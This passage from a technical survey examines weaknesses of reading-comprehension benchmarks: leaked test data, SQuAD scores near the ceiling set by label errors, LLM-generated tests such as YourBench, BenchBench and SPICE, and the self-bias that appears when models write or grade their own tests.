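The harm from leaked test data depends on how the dataset is used. In an ordinary reading test, a model that has memorised the gold answers can reproduce the exact boundaries of a span, which raises its exact-match score without any reading. In a long-context test, the model no longer has to find the relevant paragraph. Leaked passages do not harm a closed-book test, which measures what a model has learned, but leaked answers turn it into a test of whether the model has seen the dataset. Leaks also distort studies of confidence, since a model may be sure of an answer only because it has seen the question. In a refusal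 test, a model could recognise an unanswerable question from training and decline to answer without checking the passage.

According to the Olmo 3 report, some benchmarks also stop being informative once scores approach the limit set by labelling errors. SQuAD 2.0 appears to have reached that point. Half of its questions are marked unanswerable, and if the passage does answer about 7% of these, a perfect reader who answers them will lose 3.5 points over the whole set. The 5% to 6% of faulty questions that hand checks found in the first SQuAD could lower the score by up to three more points. A perfect reader would then score about 94 to 96, and the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B already scores 94.2. To go much higher, a model would have to learn the annotators' mistakes. The fine-tuned model may have started to do so, as it answered only 5.4% of the questions marked unanswerable, fewer than the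 share that seem to have answers.

High scores are less of a problem in the other uses. A long-context test starts with questions that models answer well from a short text, so any drop in score must come from the added length. In a refusal test, label errors are again the problem, because the few remaining failures may be correct answers to mislabelled questions. Models score further below the maximum on closed-book tests, but underspecified questions lower the highest achievable score by an unknown amount.

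### Whether to keep using them

The best argument for keeping these datasets is that they are cheap to run and still informative about small or unfinished models. In *Byte Language Models*, the largest ordinary model scored 19 points higher on SQuAD than the smallest. Developers can run the test many times during training to see whether a change helped, without paying for a judge. Researchers have also rechecked SQuAD so often that its faults are better known than those of most newer datasets.

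Some span-answer datasets are still hard for language models. ODESIA, a leaderboard run by a Spanish university, includes a 2024 set of span questions about science news from Cambridge University. RoBERTa large, a model from 2019, leads with an F1 of 46, ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at 41. These are small models, and stronger ones might do much better, but the scores are far below the near-ceiling results on SQuAD. Models also have room to improve in languages with little training text. *Y-NQ*, by Costa-jussà, Chen and colleagues, compared reading comprehension in English and Yorùbá, a West African language. Models did consistently worse in Yorùbá, although its documents were much shorter. The answers in that set are open-ended, so the result reflects reading comprehension more than the ability to copy a span.

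Changing the format of old questions can also make them harder. In the pooled test from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, models match several questions to one shared list of options, and some questions have no correct option. Gemini 3.8 Flash got every question in a group right, which included declining those with no correct option, in only 30% of groups.

The case against using span-answer datasets is strongest for comparisons between leading models. Their remaining errors on SQuAD come largely from faulty labels and disagreements about where a span ends, and the order of two models can change with the scoring method, as it did for Claude and Gemini. Even with a harder format and a lenient judge, models may have memorised the answers and some gold answers will still be wrong. The next section covers questions written from documents that appeared after a model's training. These avoid memorisation,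 but each one again has to be checked for soundness.

A developer who still wants a SQuAD score for a strong model can make it more useful by running the test with and without the passages and publishing the prompt and scoring method. If the model does almost as well without the passages, its score mainly measures memory.

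## Tests that language models generate from documents

SQuAD's questions have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on them, and the best scores are close to the maximum that faulty labels allow. Writing new questions about documents outside the model's training data reduces both problems. Paying people to do this for every generation of models is slow and expensive, so developers now use language models to write the tests. But the model that writes a test is often one of the models being tested.

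### How YourBench builds a test

*YourBench* turns a user's documents into questions in six steps:

1. A program converts each PDF, Word file or web page into plain text, and a model describes any pictures in words.
2. A program divides the text into chunks. It starts a new chunk where neighbouring sentences differ in meaning, or where the current chunk would become too long. It also joins some distant chunks so that a question can draw on several parts of the document.
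3. DeepSeek-V3 writes a short summary of the whole document, which supplies context for chunks that are unclear alone.
4. Several models each receive a chunk and the summary, and write questions with answers. For each answer, they must quote the words of the chunk that support it. They write nothing if the chunk holds only advertisements or menus.
5. A program compares the quotations with the chunk and drops questions whose quotations match poorly.
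6. A program removes near-duplicates.

The fifth step allows small copying errors. If M is the number of characters that a quotation shares, in order, with the closest stretch of the chunk, then

similarity = 2M ÷ (length of the quotation + length of the stretch)

Suppose a model quotes "The stone came from Lune quarry", leaving out "the" before "Lune". The quotation has 31 characters and the matching stretch of the Harrow Bridge passage has 35, so the similarity is (2 × 31) ÷ (31 + 35), or 0.94. This is above the threshold of 0.85, so the question stays. But "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1874" scores 0.97, even though one digit differs from the passage and makes the answer wrong.

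The program also checks only the quotation, so the question "Who designed the wooden bridge?" with the answer "Anna Teller" and the quotation "It was designed by Anna Teller" gets a perfect score. Anyone using this method for span questions would need to add an exact search for the answer and a round-trip filter.

In the last step, the program groups questions with very similar meanings, keeps one from each group and gives it a weight equal to the group's size. If four models each generate a question about who designed the Harrow Bridge, the program keeps one and counts it four times. This treats repetition as a sign of importance, but several models may generate the same question because models tend to write questions about that kind of fact.

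### How many of the questions are sound

Twenty trained annotators checked 2,000 of the questions, with three rating each one. A question was valid if most of its raters found it clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text alone. About 85% were valid. The other 15% or so is roughly three times the share of faulty questions that hand checks found in SQuAD, though the standards differed. The valid share was 96% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 81% for Qwen2.5 32B and lower for some other models. However, o3-mini's questions were also the least varied.

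*YourBench* reports agreement of 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement than Cohen's kappa when most ratings are the same. If about four in five individual ratings were "valid", about 80% of pairs of ratings would have agreed and kappa would be only about 0.4, close to the 0.39 for the health-guidance experts.

The annotators had the text in front of them, so their ratings don't show whether a question can be answered without it. To guard against memorised answers, the team collected 7,368 documents, including news, legal texts and company reports, all published after 1 March 2025. That worked for the models of early 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have read them, so testers have to keep collecting new ones. Recent documents also repeat old facts, so testers still need to run the model without the documents.

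### Whether generated and human-written tests agree

*YourBench* recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, to compare its output with an established test. It generated new questions from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, for under $15 in total. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 took both versions, and the paper reports that their average scores ranked them in the same order on both.

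Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. If n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's places on the two tests, then

ρ = 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If two neighbours among eight models swap places, D is 2 and ρ is 0.98.

The reported value of 1.00 is very unlikely to be luck, since eight models can be ranked in 40,320 orders. But it is weak evidence that the generated test can separate models of similar strength. The eight models scored from 50% to over 80% on the original questions, so almost any sensible test of knowledge would put most of them in the same order.

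On the generated questions, an older Qwen model with 72 billion parameters averages 69.6% over the seven subjects and a newer one with 7 billion averages 69.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. These averages are calculated from the paper's subject scores. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly and put the smaller model ahead on the generated test but behind on the original. The correlation between the models' average scores on the two tests is 0.96. If the eight models were a random sample, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.99.

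The two tests agree much less when each subject counts separately, with ρ = 0.30 over all 56 combinations of model and subject. Much of the mismatch seems to come from changes in subject difficulty, which are visible in the scores of the weakest and strongest models for four of the seven subjects.

| Subject | Original questions, weakest to strongest model | Generated questions, weakest to strongest model |
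|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 44% to 93% | 45% to 77% |
| Social science | 58% to 92% | 34% to 52% |
| Virology | 42% to 56% | 38% to 65% |
| World religions | 57% to 91% | 37% to 58% |

*YourBench* describes its questions as harder, but seven of the eight models did better on the generated virology questions. In social science, seven models scored within six points of each other, and the best model got barely half the questions right. The questions may have asked about details that no model had learned, but wrong gold answers would also lower every model's score, and the scores can't show which happened.

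MMLU's questions have no passages, so this comparison concerns knowledge, not reading. In a more relevant study, summarised in *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks, Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The questions met the annotation guidelines but were easier for models than the human-written originals. This fits the PAQ paper's suggestion that generated questions may be easier because their wording is clearer. *SHELF* also cites Majurski and Matuszek, who found that tests generated from documents can reproduce the rankings of human-written ones.

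Model rankings on generated and existing tests can also agree only moderately. *SynthDocBench* (2026) is a generated test with 1,788 questions about 200 reports containing text and charts. Its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.66 with the ranking from an existing test of long documents. GPT-4o came second on the existing test and third on the generated one.

Some researchers have asked models to judge the tests directly. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates tests for AI systems that do scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated the generated tests above human-written ones in every field, but the same two models had written the generated tests. Because they agreed, the result is less likely to reflect one judge's taste, but both may prefer text written by models.

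### How models differ as test makers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models make tests. The models wrote questions from "domain cards" rather than documents. These cards summarise existing tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and list topics, typical terms and a few sample questions. Six models each wrote about 300 questions for each of nine versions of these subjects, with quotas for difficulty and format. Two more models did the same for computer science in English.

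At least ten models answered every question. Programs and an LLM judge flagged questions that were badly formed or ambiguous or had wrong gold answers, and removing these reduced the set from 16,669 to 14,893. The results form a table of average scores, with a row for each answering model and a column for each question maker. Comparing scores along a row shows whether a model does better on some makers' tests than on others.

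The researchers also calculated each question's discrimination, the correlation between getting that question right and doing well on the rest of the test. A good question has a clearly positive value. A negative value means weaker models answered it correctly more often than stronger ones, which may mean the gold answer is wrong.

| Maker | Questions removed | Average discrimination | Questions with negative discrimination |
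|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% |

Makers with more faulty questions also tended to write questions that discriminated less, with a correlation of −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are bad. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on six makers and depends heavily on GPT-5 mini. Without GPT-5 mini, it weakens to about −0.15.

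A model's skill at answering questions was a poor guide to its skill at writing them. The rank correlation was 0.37, too weak to be sure of with so few models. The model that wrote the best questions also varied by subject. Qwen3-Next, last in the table, wrote the most discriminating computer science questions in Chinese. The filters removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's computer science questions in English and 23.9% in Chinese. The generated tests preserved the reference ranking of models much better in some subjects than in others.

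Two people audited 150 of the questions and found a fatal flaw in 3.4% of those they both rated. They agreed on whether a question had a fatal flaw 97.3% of the time, mostly because nearly every question passed. When they rated ambiguity from 1 to 5, they disagreed more than chance would predict, so the audit is weak evidence of whether each question had only one answer.

### Tests that favour their makers

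The *BenchBench* table can show whether models do better on questions from their own company. In English computer science, OpenAI's models scored 2.6 points higher on OpenAI's questions than on other makers' questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on Claude's. These differences are hard to interpret because they aren't adjusted for how hard each maker's questions are.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, corrected for difficulty by dividing a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They calculated a model's self-bias by subtracting its ratio on a human-written test from its ratio on the test it generated. If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 70% on a human-written test, where they also average 70%, its ratios are 1.10 and 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10. Across seven models, the average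 self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Three experiments tested where this advantage comes from. To measure the effect of wording, each model rephrased human-written questions and then answered them. To measure the effect of topic, each model answered its own questions after another model, o3-mini, had rephrased them and supplied new gold answers. To measure the effect of wrong gold answers, each model supplied the gold answers to human-written questions.

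| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong gold answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong gold answers mattered most because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it takes the test. The same can happen with span questions. If a model writes "Who designed the wooden bridge?" with the gold answer "Anna Teller" for a passage that doesn't answer the question, it may well give that answer again and get a mark for it, while a model that correctly declines to answer gets none.

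In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of writing a test from the effect of grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several less widely used languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. Either the model that wrote the texts or an independent translation metric then graded the translations. In a third arrangement, the models graded translations of texts written by people.

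For each text, the researchers ranked the three models on each model's test. They then subtracted each model's average place on the other two models' tests from its place on its own test. A negative difference means that the model ranked higher on its own test, and −1 is an advantage of one full place.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
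| Graded only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading add up, since the two together always produced more bias than writing alone. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more bias than both together. Grading seems to be the larger problem, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the texts were different. Scoring span answers by exact match or F1 avoids grading bias because no model does the grading.

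These biases were large enough to change the models' ranking. The next table gives each model's average rank when the model that generated the test also graded the answers. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on the test it generated, and Claude came last on the other two. The models were close in quality, so their order could easily change. All three tests ranked three weaker open models in the same order, but none of those models had generated a test.

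The bias was also largest in languages where the models were weak. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same words over and over, and Gemini removed this repetition better than the other models did when translating the texts. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara, the bias was at most 0.15 in size. The pattern was similar for chatbot questions, though GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. Writing style therefore probably has little effect on an English span dataset.

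### Reducing the bias

Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 texts, out of each model's 200, that were least like its other texts. When an independent metric did the grading, bias was lower on these texts than on 50 random ones for all three models, and Claude's disappeared. When the models that generated the texts also graded, only Gemini's bias clearly shrank, from −0.34 to −0.25. Claude's moved only from −0.62 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's did not improve.

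*SILENCER* uses several models to write one test. The models pool their lists of topics, rephrase each other's questions, and reconsider their gold answers after seeing the others' answers. A program then combines their questions, taking more from models whose tests give results that agree with the pooled results. Averaged over three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The process uses about 30% more computation, measured by the amount of text processed.

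Most of the improvement came from pooling questions written by different models. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and gold answers lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the models' questions in equal shares then lowered it to 0.022, and using unequal shares lowered it to 0.014. Pooling helps partly because a model that wrote a seventh of the questions can gain an advantage on only that seventh.

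Removing the bias does not remove the faulty questions. According to o3-mini, the share of correct gold answers in mathematics rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong. The simplest precaution against the bias is to leave the model that wrote a test, and other models from the same company, out of the ranking.

### Questions meant to be answered without the document

Some developers generate questions from documents to train a model's reasoning. These questions are useful only if they can be answered without the document. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Meta, one model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with a gold answer. As the Reasoner, it tries to answer the question eight times without the document. Training rewards the Reasoner for correct answers and the Challenger for questions of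 the right difficulty.

If p is the share of correct answers, the Challenger's reward depends on the variance p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right:

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

The Challenger receives a reward of 1 for a question that the Reasoner answers correctly in four of eight attempts. The reward falls to 0.82 for two correct answers and to 0.04 for none or eight. Badly formatted questions incur a penalty of 0.1. As the Reasoner improves, the Challenger has to write harder questions to keep receiving the full reward.

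This reverses the ranking of two of the Harrow Bridge questions. "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" is an excellent reading question, but the Reasoner could never answer it without the passage, so the Challenger would earn almost nothing for it. "What destroyed the wooden bridge?" is a weak reading question because people can guess "flood", but the Challenger would earn the full reward if the Reasoner guessed correctly half the time. The answer also no longer has to be a span of the passage.

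An example from the paper shows how the questions change during training. From a passage about eclipses, the Challenger first asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later it described an invented planet whose moon exactly covers its star, gave the moon's size and distance, and asked how far away the star was. The document gives the answer, 149,600,000 km, as the distance from Earth to the Sun, but the Reasoner can work it out from the question if it knows the Sun's diameter.

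On 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which measured reading comprehension, the average score of a small Qwen model rose from 35.8 to 44.9. In a separate comparison, training with documents gave a score of 43.9, compared with 40.7 without them. Documents help partly by supplying reliable gold answers. In R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model invented questions without a source, gold-answer accuracy fell from 79% to 63% within a few rounds.

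Uniqueness still matters in this kind of training, but the reward doesn't enforce it. Suppose the Challenger asks when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out and stores 16 November 2001, the date of the cinema release, as the answer. If the Reasoner gives this date in half of its eight attempts and the date of the London premiere in the other half, it will be marked right four times, and the ambiguous question will earn the highest possible reward.
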